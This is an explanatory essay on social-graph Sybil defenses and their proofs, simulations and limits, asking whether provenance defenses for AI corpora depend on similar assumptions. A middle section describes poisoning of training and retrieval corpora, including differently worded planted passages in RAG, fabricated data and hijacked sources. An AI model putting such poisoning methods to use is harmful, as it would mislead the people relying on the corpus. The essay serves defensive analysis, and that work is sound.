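# Graph-based Sybil defenses and the assumptions behind data provenance defenses for AI

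## Sybil attacks, AI corpora and data provenance

In a Sybil attack, one person or organization runs many identities on a computer system and passes them off as different people. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a patient with sixteen personalities. From 2006 on, computer scientists tried to detect such identities from the pattern of links in social networks and proved theorems about how well the detection would work. Later measurements of real networks cast doubt on whether the theorems' assumptions hold in practice.

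Developers of AI systems now face a seemingly similar problem. Their models learn from and look things up in huge collections of text that strangers can add to. Some defenses judge a text by its source. Like the social-network defenses, these may depend on attackers finding it hard to win over sources that others already trust.

### Counting accounts and counting people

Suppose a website lets its members vote on which of two restaurants to recommend. Sixty members vote for the first restaurant and forty for its rival. The rival's owner then registers thirty more accounts and votes with each of them, so the rival wins by seventy to sixty. The site correctly counted one vote per account, but it meant to count one vote per person.

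*Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, 2012) gives bogus votes on Digg and YouTube as examples of Sybil attacks. Sybil attacks can also undermine protocols designed to cope with participants who misbehave arbitrarily. Virtually all such protocols assume that at least two thirds of the participants are honest, according to *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006). An attacker who can create identities at will can break that assumption.

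### Douceur's impossibility result

John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* named the problem and showed how little can be done about it among strangers. Douceur separates an entity (the person or machine) from an identity (what others see of it). Earlier research had mostly tried to make identities persistent, so that they can be reused later, and unforgeable, so that nobody else can use them. A cryptographic key achieves both, but neither property shows that two keys belong to different people.

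Douceur's model assumes that every message from an honest participant arrives, cryptography works, and nobody can flood the network. These assumptions favor the defender, which makes the negative result stronger. Without a trusted authority, a participant can accept a newcomer only by testing it directly or by relying on others who vouch for it, and Douceur proves two limits on each method.

A direct test must demand something one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time an ordinary computer needs for one. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can then pass as ρ participants. If the weakest participant has an old laptop, an attacker with a thousand times its computing power gets a thousand identities. The tests must also run simultaneously, or the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another, each under a new name,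 without limit.

Vouching is no more effective. If a system accepts any identity that *q* accepted identities vouch for, attackers who hold *q* accepted identities can add as many more as they like. Even a single attacker with minimal resources can get multiple identities accepted if the honest participants do their testing at different times. The attacker splits the participants into groups of *q* and shows each group a different identity. With 1,000 honest participants and three required vouchers, the attacker can obtain 333 identities.

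Preventing Sybil attacks without an authority would therefore require nearly equal resources for everyone, simultaneous testing across the whole system, and more vouchers per newcomer than there are failures in the system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale. The impossibility result covers only what strangers can establish by exchanging messages. It leaves open how many resources a defender can force an attacker to use, and what a defender could do with other kinds of information.

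It also leaves open how the authority can make sure that each entity gets exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but notes that the certifier must still meet this requirement. Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. Douceur's example is CFS, a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses and so depended on ICANN, which coordinates those addresses. A privacy feature proposed for the next generation of addresses, unrelated to CFS, would have removed much of that protection.

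Yu, Kaminsky and their coauthors mention several reasons for open systems to avoid an explicit authority: it is hard to find one that users worldwide would trust, it could be a single point of failure, and some users would stay away if they had to show a license or pay. Cheap substitutes such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell humans from programs, stop only casual attackers. *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (Yu, 2011) puts the market price of solving 1,000 CAPTCHAs at a few dollars.

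### Cheap identities, costly links

The social-graph defenses use information about who knows whom, which is missing from Douceur's model, in which participants are strangers. Anyone can open a thousand accounts in an afternoon, but persuading a thousand people to treat those accounts as trusted colleagues should take far longer. SybilGuard relies on this difference, as does its sequel, *SybilLimit*, which Yu, Gibbons and colleagues published in 2008.

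In these designs, each identity is a point in a graph, and a link represents trust between two people in the real world. The honest identities and the links among them form the honest region, and the attacker's identities, called Sybils, form the Sybil region. A link between an honest identity and a Sybil is an attack edge. In SybilGuard, two friends set up a shared secret key outside the system, and an honest user shares a key with at most one of an attacker's accounts. The number of attack edges therefore depends on how many honest people the attacker has fooled, not on how many accounts the attacker opens.

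A program can check this idea using two measures. As an example, consider a network in which ten people on the left all know one another, ten people on the right all know one another, and one friendship connects the two groups.

Conductance is the share of a group's links that lead out of the group. For a group *S*,

conductance(*S*) = (links that leave *S*) ÷ (sum, over the members of *S*, of the number of links each has).

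Each person on the left has nine links inside the group, which makes ninety, and the bridge adds one. The group's conductance is therefore 1/91, or about 0.011. The conductance of a whole graph is the lowest conductance of any group that has no more than half of the total link count.

In a random walk, a walker moves at each step from one person to a randomly chosen friend. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the walker's position hardly depends on the starting point. (The usual cutoff requires that the chance of finding the walker in any given set of people be within 1/4 of its long-run value.) In a single group of twenty people who all know one another, one step is enough. With the bridge, a walker starting from a typical spot on the left has about one chance in 91 of crossing at the next step, and is still on the left after ten steps roughly nine times in ten. By a standard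 inequality, the mixing time is at least 1 ÷ (4 × conductance), so here it is at least 23 steps.

Suppose the right-hand group belongs to an attacker who has one friendship outside it, and all the attacker's accounts are linked to each other. With two accounts, the group's conductance is 1/3. With five it is 1/21, and with ten it is 1/91. Each added account makes the group more isolated by this measure, unless the attacker also gains more outside links. A couple of fake accounts can therefore go unnoticed in a large network, but a thousand connected to it through one friendship should stand out.

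The left and right sides of the example also have identical numbers, so no calculation on the links can determine which side is the attacker's. Somebody has to supply a trusted seed, an identity assumed honest, from which the program works outward. Viswanath and colleagues list this among three assumptions common to all the schemes for detecting Sybils. The other two are that the honest region mixes fast and that an attacker cannot establish an arbitrary number of links into it. The mixing assumption is important because two groups of honest people with one friendship between them would produce exactly the same figures as an attack. The links also have to reflect real relationships. Yu warns that Facebook friends may not know each other in real life, and considers such weak ties insufficient for Sybil defense.

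### How text enters an AI corpus

A training corpus is the text from which a language model learns. Developers build much of it with crawlers, programs that fetch and store web pages, and then filter out duplicates, spam and poor writing. A retrieval corpus is the text that a finished system searches when someone asks it a question, such as a company's files, an encyclopedia or a large part of the web. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever picks a handful of passages that match the question, and the language model, called the reader, writes an answer from them. A poisoned document is a text that somebody places in a corpus to change a model's behavior or answers. In training it is one item among a vast number, but in retrieval it must rank among the few passages given to the reader.

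The same web page can end up in both a training corpus and a search index. OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search results. Site owners can allow or refuse each one through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. If an owner allows both, the company may use a single crawl for both purposes. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that every major AI vendor now publishes named crawlers for training and retrieval, and that about 13% of 668,523 sites sampled in September 2026 had explicit rules for them. These controls help owners who want to keep their text out, but they don't stop attackers from publishing pages for crawlers to collect.

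Anyone who can publish a web page, or contribute to a site that accepts edits, code or comments, can therefore try to add data to a corpus. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), which concerns fabricated scientific data, argues that an attack needs only false data on the open web, with no hidden instructions to the AI system. Such data can gain credibility by looking like a normal scientific product, or through download counts, upvotes and GitHub stars, all of which an attacker can inflate. These two sources of credibility can reinforce each other as people and programs share the data.

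An attacker may be able to change the sources that a corpus already draws on. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on hidden flaws in AI models, describes web-scale datasets as fragmented and sometimes short-lived. Training relies on the sources being legitimate and stable, so a change at the source can go unnoticed. The report calls for ways to detect when someone has hijacked a supposedly authoritative source.

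Researchers already apply the term "Sybil" to retrieval. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) defines a "polymorphic sybil group" as a set of planted passages that support the same wrong answer in different words. The attacker can query the system and add passages, but cannot alter existing ones. In the released benchmark, each group has six passages written by a language model. The procedure rewrote any group in which two passages shared too much vocabulary, and pairs in the final set have an average overlap score of 0.32, where 1 means identical vocabulary. A second, larger model checked which answer each passage supports. The variety matters because a filter can easily delete six copies of one text, but six differently worded passages look like independent sources, just as fake accounts look like separate voters in the restaurant example.

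### Three jobs called provenance

A provenance defense admits, weights or removes data according to where it came from. The word "provenance" covers at least three different jobs, and a defense can do one without doing the others.

One is tracing origin, which means recording which site, person or process supplied an item and what has happened to it since. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) covers attacks on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts that AI agents consult. It notes that agents currently see a snapshot of the graph with no history of its individual entries, and proposes showing them what changed, when, and who changed it.

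Proving that data is unaltered is a separate task. For this, *Oracle Poisoning* proposes using a signed hash to tie each entry to the event that created or modified it. The hash is a short fingerprint of the data, which a key holder vouches for with a digital signature. The agent would treat an entry without a valid chain of these signed records as unverified. This would expose direct tampering with the database, but not a false document that arrived through the normal intake, because that document's records would be valid.

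The remaining problem is judging whether the source deserves trust. If a newly registered website publishes a fabricated medical study, an archive can record exactly where the study came from and a signature can prove that nobody has altered it since, but neither reveals the fabrication. The records also don't show whether six such websites have six different owners. A signing key is persistent and unforgeable, the two properties that researchers before Douceur had mostly studied, but one attacker can hold any number of keys. The comparison with Sybil defenses mainly concerns this judgment of trust and the question of how many independent sources there are.

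### The comparison as a hypothesis

The idea of taking the graph methods beyond social networks is not new. Yu suggested in 2011 that the same insights might help protect PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them, against Sybil web pages. For AI corpora the proposed correspondences are these:

| Social network | AI corpus | What the comparison requires |
|---|---|---|
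| Identity | Page or domain | An attacker can create many at little cost |
| Friendship | Hyperlink, citation or accepted edit | Trusted sources rarely grant one to an attacker |
| Trusted seed | Approved source | The source stays honest after approval |
| Accepted Sybil | Admitted poisoned document | The system can tolerate a few |

On this reading, an attack edge in a corpus is any act by which a trusted source or filter lets in the attacker's content. The hypothesis is that provenance defenses work only while such acts are rare, and that they will fail as the graph defenses did if attackers can easily induce those acts.

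Nothing so far establishes this, and each row of the table could be wrong. A friendship in SybilGuard requires two people who share a secret, whereas one editor can add a hyperlink without looking closely at the page. An approved website can change hands. The last row may be the weakest. Yu explains that a Sybil defense doesn't need to catch every fake, because the system behind it can tolerate some. A typical agreement protocol with 1,000 honest participants can tolerate nearly 500 Sybils. A model that answers an obscure question from five retrieved passages can tolerate far fewer fakes.

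## What the theorems guaranteed, and on what conditions

SybilGuard and SybilLimit help one user at a time decide whether to accept a stranger. Yu and colleagues call the user the verifier and the stranger the suspect. Accepting a suspect means being willing to deal with it, for example by storing a backup on its computer. Neither system has a central server with a map of the network. Each user's software has a record only of that user's friends and passes messages through them.

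The attacker's region should be connected to the rest of the network by only a few links. The designs use random walks rather than searching for this narrow cut directly. A direct search requires a map of the network, and even with one, finding the narrowest cut is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known.

### SybilGuard's fixed routes

In an ordinary random walk, each person on the path picks the next one at random when the walk reaches them. SybilGuard instead uses random routes, in which each user's software makes its random choices once, in advance, and keeps to them. Suppose Ann's friends are Bob, Carol and Dave. Her software might draw up a table that sends routes arriving from Bob on to Dave, routes from Dave to Carol, and routes from Carol to Bob.

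If two routes reach Ann from Bob, she sends both to Dave, who also sends both to the same neighbor. Routes that cross a link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on. Routes can also be traced backward, because anything Ann sends to Dave must have come from Bob. Only one route crosses a given link in a given direction at a given step number.

Each user starts a route of *l* steps and registers a public key, which serves as the user's identity, with everyone along it. The verifier accepts a suspect if their two routes have a person in common and that person has the suspect's key on record. (In the full protocol each user sends one route through every friend, and the verifier accepts a suspect if at least half of the verifier's routes do.)

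Suppose an attacker has fooled one honest user and runs 100,000 accounts. Routes from those accounts can enter the honest region only over the single attack edge, where they merge and can differ only in how many steps they have already taken. The honest user at the other end keeps a register for that link with *l* lines, one for each possible step number, and each line holds one key. The attacker can write any keys on those lines but cannot add lines. The attacker can therefore get at most *l* Sybils accepted through one attack edge, however many accounts it runs.

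This favors short routes, but the routes of honest users must be long enough to meet. The required length comes from the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even. Similarly, suppose the verifier's route contains 1,000 people drawn at random from a million honest users, and the suspect's route contains another 1,000. That makes a million pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so on average there is one match, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. With 2,000 people on each route, the chance is 98%. So if there are *n* honest users, routes with roughly √*n* random people on them are long enough.

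However, successive people on a route are friends, so they are not random draws. In a fast-mixing network, a walker's position is nearly independent of where it was about log *n* steps earlier. Collecting √*n* independent draws therefore takes about √*n* log *n* steps, and SybilGuard uses routes of that length. In an artificial network of a million users, Yu and colleagues found that 1,906 steps were enough for 95% of pairs to meet. The figure of roughly 2,000 accepted Sybils per attack edge comes from this route length.

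### The chance of walking into the Sybil region

All this assumes that the verifier's own route stays among honest users. A route escapes if it ever crosses an attack edge. From there on the attacker controls it and can fake meetings with any number of Sybils. For a walk of *l* steps from a randomly chosen honest user, in a network with *g* attack edges, Yu and colleagues prove that

probability of escape ≤ *g* × *l* ÷ *n*.

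This follows from a counting argument. Because routes can be traced backward, at most one route leaves the honest region over a given attack edge as its first step, at most one as its second step, and so on. At most *l* routes can therefore leave over each attack edge, and at most *gl* over all *g* of them. If each of the *n* honest users starts one route, the share that leaves is at most *gl*/*n*.

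In a network with a million honest users and walks of 10 steps, 10,000 attack edges give a bound of 10,000 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1, so at least nine walks in ten stay in the honest region on average. With 100,000 attack edges the bound is 1, which gives no information because no probability can be higher than 1. For SybilGuard's routes of 1,906 steps, the bound reaches 1 at about 525 attack edges with the same million users.

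The true probability can be much lower than the bound, which assumes the worst case, where every escaping route starts from a user with only one friend. If everyone has 20 friends, each user picks one of 20 possible routes, and the same count gives *gl*/(20*n*), or 0.05 for 100,000 attack edges and 10 steps. This helps explain why SybilGuard's routes did much better in simulation than in the worst case. Yu and colleagues report that the escape probability in the million-user network rose above one half at about 15,000 attack edges.

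The bound is also an average over honest users. With 1,000 attack edges and 10 steps, the average is at most 0.01, so no more than a tenth of users can face a probability above 0.1. Those users will mostly be close to attack edges. Yu gives the example of a user with ten neighbors, only one of whom is honest. To that user, the Sybil region looks more like their own region than the honest region does. The theorems guarantee nothing to such users, and Yu regards this as a penalty for making bad friends.

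### SybilLimit's many short walks

The theorems describe how quantities grow with the size of the network. A quantity is O(log *n*) if it stays below some fixed multiple of log *n* once *n* is large. The condition *g* = o(√*n*/log *n*) means that the ratio of *g* to √*n*/log *n* approaches zero as the network grows.

SybilGuard needs *g* to grow more slowly than √*n*/log *n* for three reasons. First, if *l* is √*n* log *n*, the escape bound becomes *g* log *n*/√*n*, which shrinks toward zero only under that condition. Second, the condition keeps the accepted Sybils to a vanishing share of all users. Third, users estimate how long their routes should be by sending out trial routes, which can escape too.

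SybilLimit replaces the long route with many short ones. If there are *m* links among honest users, each user runs about √*m* walks of about log *n* steps. In the networks of roughly a million users that Yu and colleagues tested, each user ran between 8,000 and 12,000 walks of 10 steps. Each of a user's walks uses an independent set of routing tables, and routes within the same set still merge. Only the last link of a walk, called its tail, matters. A suspect registers a key at each of its tails, and the verifier considers accepting the suspect only if the two have a tail in common.

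The proof depends on the switch from people to links. Long walks pass through people with many friends more often than through others, but they are equally likely to end on any link, whatever the shape of the network. About √*m* tails each are therefore enough for two honest users to share one, and a suspect with far fewer will probably share none.

An attacker can actually register more keys than before. With *r* sets of tables and walks of *w* steps, one attack edge gives access to as many as *r* × *w* tails in the honest region. If every one of them got a Sybil accepted, SybilLimit would be worse than SybilGuard. But the verifier has only *r* tails, spread evenly over the 2*m* directions in which a walk can cross a link, so the expected number of matches with the attacker's tails is

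*r* × (*r* × *g* × *w*) ÷ 2*m*.

Since *r* is about √*m*, the *r*² and the *m* cancel, leaving a constant multiple of *g* × *w*. Because *w* is about log *n*, this comes to O(log *n*) Sybils per attack edge. Each match gets at most one Sybil accepted, so the attacker does best by giving each tail to a different Sybil.

Some walks will still escape. If 10,000 walks each have an escape probability of 0.01, about 100 will end under the attacker's control, where the attacker can fake any number of matches. SybilLimit limits the damage with a balance condition. The verifier's software counts how many suspects each tail has admitted. It assigns each new suspect to the least-used tail that matches, and refuses the suspect if that tail's count would rise too far above the average. In the tests, the limit was four times the average count or four times log *r*, whichever was larger. Honest suspects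 spread fairly evenly over the tails, so few of them should be refused. The escaped tails make up at most about *gw*/*n* of the total and can admit only a few times their share of roughly *n* users, which is again a multiple of *g* × *w*.

The limit rises as the verifier accepts more suspects, so an attacker might try to raise it step by step. The proof shows that each increase allows only a much smaller one after it, and the total stays bounded.

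A verifier doesn't know *m*, so it finds the right number of walks by trial. It keeps doubling the number until it accepts about 95% of a set of test users, who are mostly honest because it collected them with short random walks. An attacker could fake matches to make the verifier stop early, but the attacker can't tell the test users from the real suspects, so the fake matches would also help honest suspects get accepted.

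### The two bounds compared

SybilLimit's main theorem allows for two small error rates, which can be set arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose both are 5%. If the honest region mixes fast and *g* = o(*n*/log *n*), then 95% of honest verifiers each have at least a 95% chance of accepting at least 95% of honest users and at most O(log *n*) Sybils per attack edge.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
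| Sybils accepted per attack edge | O(√*n* log *n*) | O(log *n*) |
| Condition on attack edges | *g* = o(√*n*/log *n*) | *g* = o(*n*/log *n*) |
| Sybils per attack edge, million users | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges at which Sybils equal honest users | about 500 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges at which any guarantee ends | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |

The last three rows come from experiments on an artificial network. The theorems give no cutoff for a network of a given size, because a condition such as *g* = o(*n*/log *n*) only limits how fast *g* grows with *n*. The limits of 15,000 and 100,000 attack edges mark different kinds of failure. At 15,000, most of SybilGuard's routes escape, while at 100,000, SybilLimit accepts as many Sybils as there are honest users. SybilGuard accepts that many at only about 500 attack edges, so 500 against 100,000 is the fairer comparison. Many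 applications would fail with fewer attack edges. For example, an agreement protocol that can tolerate half as many Sybils as honest users would have to stay below roughly 260 attack edges with SybilGuard and 50,000 with SybilLimit.

Yu and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can do much better. Suppose an attacker creates one link to each of 1,000 honest users and attaches five connected Sybils to each link. The network now has 5,000 Sybils, but its mixing time is still of order log *n*, as it would be for an honest network of that size, so a defense that relies only on mixing time cannot distinguish these Sybils from honest newcomers. The argument works for any fixed number of Sybils per link, so every such defense must accept at least a constant number of Sybils per attack edge. SybilLimit is within a factor of log *n* of this lower bound.

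### SybilInfer and Gatekeeper

In *SybilInfer*, Danezis and Mittal (2009) assume that the program has a map of the whole network and knows one honest identity. It runs many short walks from every identity and records only where each one started and ended. If a group is the honest region, walks that start inside it should mostly end inside it. The program can therefore take any group that contains the known honest identity and calculate how probable the records would be if that group were the honest region. Bayes' theorem converts this into a probability that the group is honest. There are too many possible groups to check them all, so the program draws a sample in which more probable groups appear more often. A user's score is the share of sampled groups that include them. Danezis and Mittal prove that, under ideal conditions, attaching Sybils to a set of compromised accounts always makes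 the set more isolated. Real networks also contain isolated honest groups, so in practice they set a threshold and guarantee only that an attack will cross it after "a certain number" of Sybils. Yu objects that this puts no limit on how many users the program will label wrongly.

Gatekeeper, a 2011 system that grew out of an earlier one for online voting, SumUp, does have such a limit. As Yu describes it, the program picks several starting users by random walk and gives each a supply of tickets in proportion to *n*. A user keeps one ticket and divides the rest among friends one level farther out, until the tickets run out. The program accepts anyone whom the tickets reach from enough different starting users. Few tickets can cross a small number of attack edges. With up to O(*n*/log *n*) attack edges, Gatekeeper accepts only O(log *g*) Sybils per attack edge, which is a constant if the number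 of attack edges is fixed. This guarantee also assumes that the honest region is "reasonably balanced": if one searches outward from each honest user in turn until half the network is covered, nearly every honest user must turn up in a substantial share of the searches. Yu knew of no theoretical evidence for this assumption, although Gatekeeper worked well in experiments on several large networks.

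### Where the proofs need each premise

| Premise | Where SybilGuard and SybilLimit use it |
|---|---|
| Few attack edges | In the escape bound, and in the count of keys that Sybils can register |
| Fast mixing among honest users | In the birthday argument; in SybilLimit also for the even spread of the verifier's tails, which limits matches with Sybils |
| An honest seed | At the start of every walk, since the bounds hold only for walks that begin with an honest user |
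| Links that reflect real trust | In no calculation; this is the reason for expecting few attack edges |

The theorems take the number of attack edges as given. In the SybilGuard paper, Yu and colleagues argue informally, without measurements, that this number will be small because it is hard to befriend many people in real life.

They are more cautious about attackers who take over the computers of honest users, because those users already have friends. They propose capping the number of links each user can have, for example at 30. Even so, in a network of a million users, compromising about 3,300 users with 30 links each, a third of one percent of the total, would produce roughly 100,000 attack edges, enough to defeat SybilLimit. A botnet, a large set of hijacked computers, helps the attacker only to the extent that its machines belong to users of the system.

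The proofs require a strict form of fast mixing. SybilLimit's proof uses a cutoff of about 1/*n* instead of the usual 1/4, or one in a million for a network of a million users. But slower mixing weakens the result gradually. Yu restates the theorem for any mixing time *t*, showing that the verifier accepts O(*t*) Sybils per attack edge if *g* = o(*n*/*t*). With a mixing time of 100 steps instead of 10, the verifier would accept about ten times as many Sybils per attack edge, and the escape bound for a million users would reach 1 at 10,000 attack edges. A designer could keep the walks short instead, but the verifier would then reject more honest users.

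Yu also suggests that the premise may be stronger than necessary. Mixing time depends on the worst starting point and the hardest region to reach, while these defenses can tolerate failure for some users. A condition on average mixing might be enough, but nobody had yet proved a theorem using one.

The honest seed is the easiest premise to satisfy in these designs, because each verifier acts as its own seed and a dishonest verifier needs no protection. Different users can therefore reach different verdicts on the same suspect, and an attacker who concentrates attack edges around one user harms only a small part of the network. Yu warns that this protection disappears if everyone adopts the verdicts of a few users, because the attacker can then target those few.

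The trust premise also requires users to exchange secret keys, for example by telephone. This takes more effort than accepting a friend request, but without it an attacker could open an account in the name of a user's friend and trick the user into accepting a link.

### The evidence for fast mixing

When SybilGuard appeared, the support for fast mixing came from proofs that certain versions of a standard model of social networks have a mixing time of order log *n*. Real networks might not mix as quickly, since people form communities with many links inside and few links out. Yu and colleagues therefore tested SybilLimit on data from the social sites Friendster and LiveJournal, and from DBLP, a database of computer science publications in which they treated co-authors as friends.

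| Network | Identities | Links | Steps per walk | Sybils accepted per attack edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendster | 932,512 | 7,835,974 | 10 | about 10 |
| LiveJournal | 900,822 | 8,737,636 | 10 | about 10 |
| DBLP | 106,002 | 625,932 | 15 | about 20 |

Yu and colleagues turned randomly chosen users into attackers until the network had the desired number of attack edges, then simulated the attacker's best strategy. Walks of 10 or 15 steps were long enough for SybilLimit to work well, but walks of 5 steps were too short on Friendster and LiveJournal. They concluded that real social networks are fast mixing, which validated the fundamental assumption of both SybilGuard and SybilLimit.

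The test was indirect, however, because it showed that SybilLimit worked with short walks on three networks but did not measure whether the walks came as close to their long-run distribution as the proof requires. A single network also can't show how mixing time grows with *n*, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

They had also removed users with fewer than five links and kept only the largest connected piece, which favored fast mixing. Yu later wrote that researchers generally agree that such pruning shortens the mixing time considerably, and that it removes more than half of the users in some sparse networks. Yu defends it as a model of an entry rule under which newcomers must make at least five links before others will accept them. Until then, a newcomer can rely on an established user's verdicts but can't contribute storage or votes. The rule is reasonable for a new system, but the results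 therefore describe networks with an entry requirement, not the networks as they were. Later measurements without pruning cast doubt on fast mixing.

Danezis and Mittal found a possible exception to the assumption that networks of honest users are fast mixing. They ran SybilInfer on a LiveJournal sample of about 33,000 users, after removing only those with fewer than three links and without planting an attack. The program still found a bottleneck that separated about 2,000 users from the rest. They could not determine whether these users were Sybils or an isolated honest community. An honest community of that size would be evidence against the assumption, but Sybils would not.

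The proofs also require fast mixing and trustworthy links in the same network. Yu has the same doubts about links between LiveJournal users who merely share journal entries as about Facebook friendships, and notes that networks of strong ties can have a quite different shape. Yu counts DBLP, one of the three networks tested, among those with strong trust. The defense needed longer walks on DBLP than on the other two, although DBLP was only about a ninth as large, and it accepted twice as many Sybils per attack edge there. Yu and colleagues had expected DBLP to mix more slowly because researchers tend to publish in close-knit groups.

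## Simulations with planted attackers

Researchers rarely know which accounts in a social network are Sybils, so they usually test a defense by adding simulated ones. Yu and colleagues did this for SybilLimit, and the practice became standard.

### The standard test

A researcher takes a real network, such as a sample of Facebook, and treats everyone in it as honest. A program then generates a Sybil region, often by preferential attachment, in which each new account links mostly to accounts that already have many links. The program adds a chosen number of attack edges between random honest users and random Sybils. The researcher then runs the defense and counts its mistakes. *Sybil Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports that most earlier research on detecting Sybils from network structure used this approach. The SybilLimit test was a variant in which random honest users became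 attackers.

A common score is the chance that the defense ranks a random Sybil below a random honest user. A perfect defense scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the defense tends to trust Sybils more than honest users.

The theorems depend on attackers having few attack edges, but in a simulation with planted attackers, the researcher chooses that number. *SybilBlind* (2018) reports a test on a Facebook network with 500 planted attack edges, or 0.06 per Sybil. It also reports a test on Twitter data, where real Sybils had an average of 181.55 attack edges each, about 3,000 times as many. If each Sybil also has ten links to other Sybils, the conductance of the Sybil region is about 0.006 in the planted case and 0.95 in the Twitter case. A defense that searches for a nearly isolated group can therefore find the planted Sybils easily, but the Twitter Sybils don't form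 such a group. However, following somebody on Twitter requires no trust, so the Twitter figure is weak evidence about networks of close friends.

The experimenter also chooses how the attacker's accounts connect. The planted Sybils link to one another, whereas *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) reports that over 70% of the Sybils found on Renren, a Chinese social network, had no links to other Sybils. Generated regions can also look artificial because two friends of the same person are often friends with each other in real networks, but preferential attachment produces few such triangles. *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (2018) warns that this difference could bias the results, since a defense might score well by detecting the generator's output.

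Counting everyone in the original network as honest can also cause errors. If the 2,000 isolated LiveJournal users that SybilInfer singled out were really Sybils, a test on that network would penalize a defense for catching them. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (2025) still objected to special assumptions, such as attack edges placed uniformly at random, and proposed several other attack strategies for generating test data.

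Researchers can still use planted attackers to measure how well a defense works if attackers get a given number of links in given places. By varying the number or the places, they can measure how much the defense depends on each assumption. They can't learn from the test how many links real attackers get, because they chose the number of links themselves.

### Four defenses and one ranking

Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, used planted attackers to look for the limits of existing defenses. They compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and SumUp, which are difficult to compare directly because each has settings that make it stricter or more lenient. They noticed that more lenient settings only added users to the accepted group and never removed any. They did not prove that this holds for every setting, but they found no exceptions.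 They could therefore treat the order in which a defense accepts users as a ranking. To get this ranking for SybilGuard, they lengthened the trusted user's walk step by step and noted when SybilGuard first accepted each user.

They first compared the rankings on an artificial network of two communities, each with 256 people, with few links between them and the trusted seed in one of them. They cut each ranking at every possible point and measured how well the resulting groups matched. The four defenses agreed most closely on the top 256 people, who were mostly the seed's own community. The rankings had little in common in how they ordered people within that community or outside it. The same pattern appeared in a Facebook network of 514 graduate students and in a network of 14,845 astrophysicists linked by joint papers. Despite their different methods, all four defenses were finding the community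 around the seed and ranking its members above everyone else.

If so, a general program for finding communities should also find Sybils. Viswanath and colleagues tried one by their coauthor Alan Mislove. The program starts with the seed and repeatedly adds the neighbor that gives the group the lowest conductance. It performed about as well as the specialized defenses.

One of these comparisons also shows how the choice of attack can favor one defense over another. It followed SybilInfer's original test by turning 100 users in a network of 1,000 into attackers, who added up to 1,000 further Sybils. SybilInfer and Mislove's program did well, while SybilGuard and SybilLimit did worse. But the attackers had 789 attack edges on average, so even the largest attack added fewer than 1.3 Sybils per attack edge. Neither SybilGuard nor SybilLimit is guaranteed to keep Sybils out when there are so few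 per attack edge.

### When honest strangers look like Sybils

A defense that trusts the seed's community may reject honest people in other communities. To test this, Viswanath and colleagues generated a network of 512 people and about 3,900 links, with no communities. They then rewired it a few links at a time, keeping each person's number of links the same, until only five links connected its two halves. At each stage, they attached 256 Sybils through 40 random attack edges.

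All four defenses did much worse as the communities became more distinct, and in the end they did little better than guessing. This is partly because about 20 of the 40 attack edges lead to the seed's half of the honest network, while only five links connect that half to the other. The seed's half is therefore better connected to the Sybils than to the rest of the honest nodes. The result doesn't contradict the theorems, because the final network is far from fast mixing. Its conductance is about 5/3,900, so its mixing time is at least about 195 steps, compared with the 10 or 15 steps that SybilLimit's walks took in its original tests.

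Viswanath and colleagues then ran simulations on eight real networks. They measured community structure by modularity, which is zero for a network with no more community structure than a random one and strongly positive for one with distinct communities. They added one Sybil to each network for every four honest users, and placed attack edges at random, equal in number to 5% of the links between honest users.

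| Network | Identities | Average links per identity | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, undergraduates | 1,208 | 71 | 0.278 |
| Advogato, software developers | 5,264 | 16 | 0.318 |
| Wikipedia votes | 7,066 | 29 | 0.350 |
| University email | 1,133 | 10 | 0.504 |
| Astrophysics co-authors | 14,845 | 16 | 0.621 |
| Facebook, graduate students | 514 | 13 | 0.644 |
| High-energy physics co-authors | 8,638 | 6 | 0.690 |
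| Relativity co-authors | 4,158 | 6 | 0.790 |

The correlation between modularity and the detection score was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the score fell in a perfectly straight line as modularity rose. This comes from only eight networks, and the ones with distinct communities also tend to have fewer links per person, which could itself slow mixing. The artificial networks are better evidence because only their community structure changed. A lighter attack on the less modular networks can't explain the trend. Each Sybil had a tenth as many attack edges as the average honest user had links, which came to about seven per Sybil for the Facebook undergraduates and about 0.6 for the relativity researchers.

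Viswanath and colleagues also kept users with few links, whom Yu and colleagues had removed from their test networks. This may explain some of the poor results on the real networks, but it can't explain those on the artificial ones, where nearly everyone had at least eight links.

### Attack edges near the seed

In the simulations so far, the attack edges were placed at random. Viswanath and colleagues next let the attacker choose targets among the *k* people closest to the seed, and shrank *k* while keeping the number of attack edges the same. On an artificial network with two communities, accuracy fell. On the Facebook network of graduate students, it fell to the level of guessing and then far below 0.5. The defenses were admitting Sybils and shutting out honest users, because the attack edges had made the Sybils part of the seed's community.

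The experiment appears to pose a serious problem for SybilLimit, whose theorem limits the number of attack edges but not their location. Yu replied that the experiment considers only the one user whom the attacker has surrounded. An attacker with a fixed number of attack edges can't surround everyone, so most users keep their guarantee.

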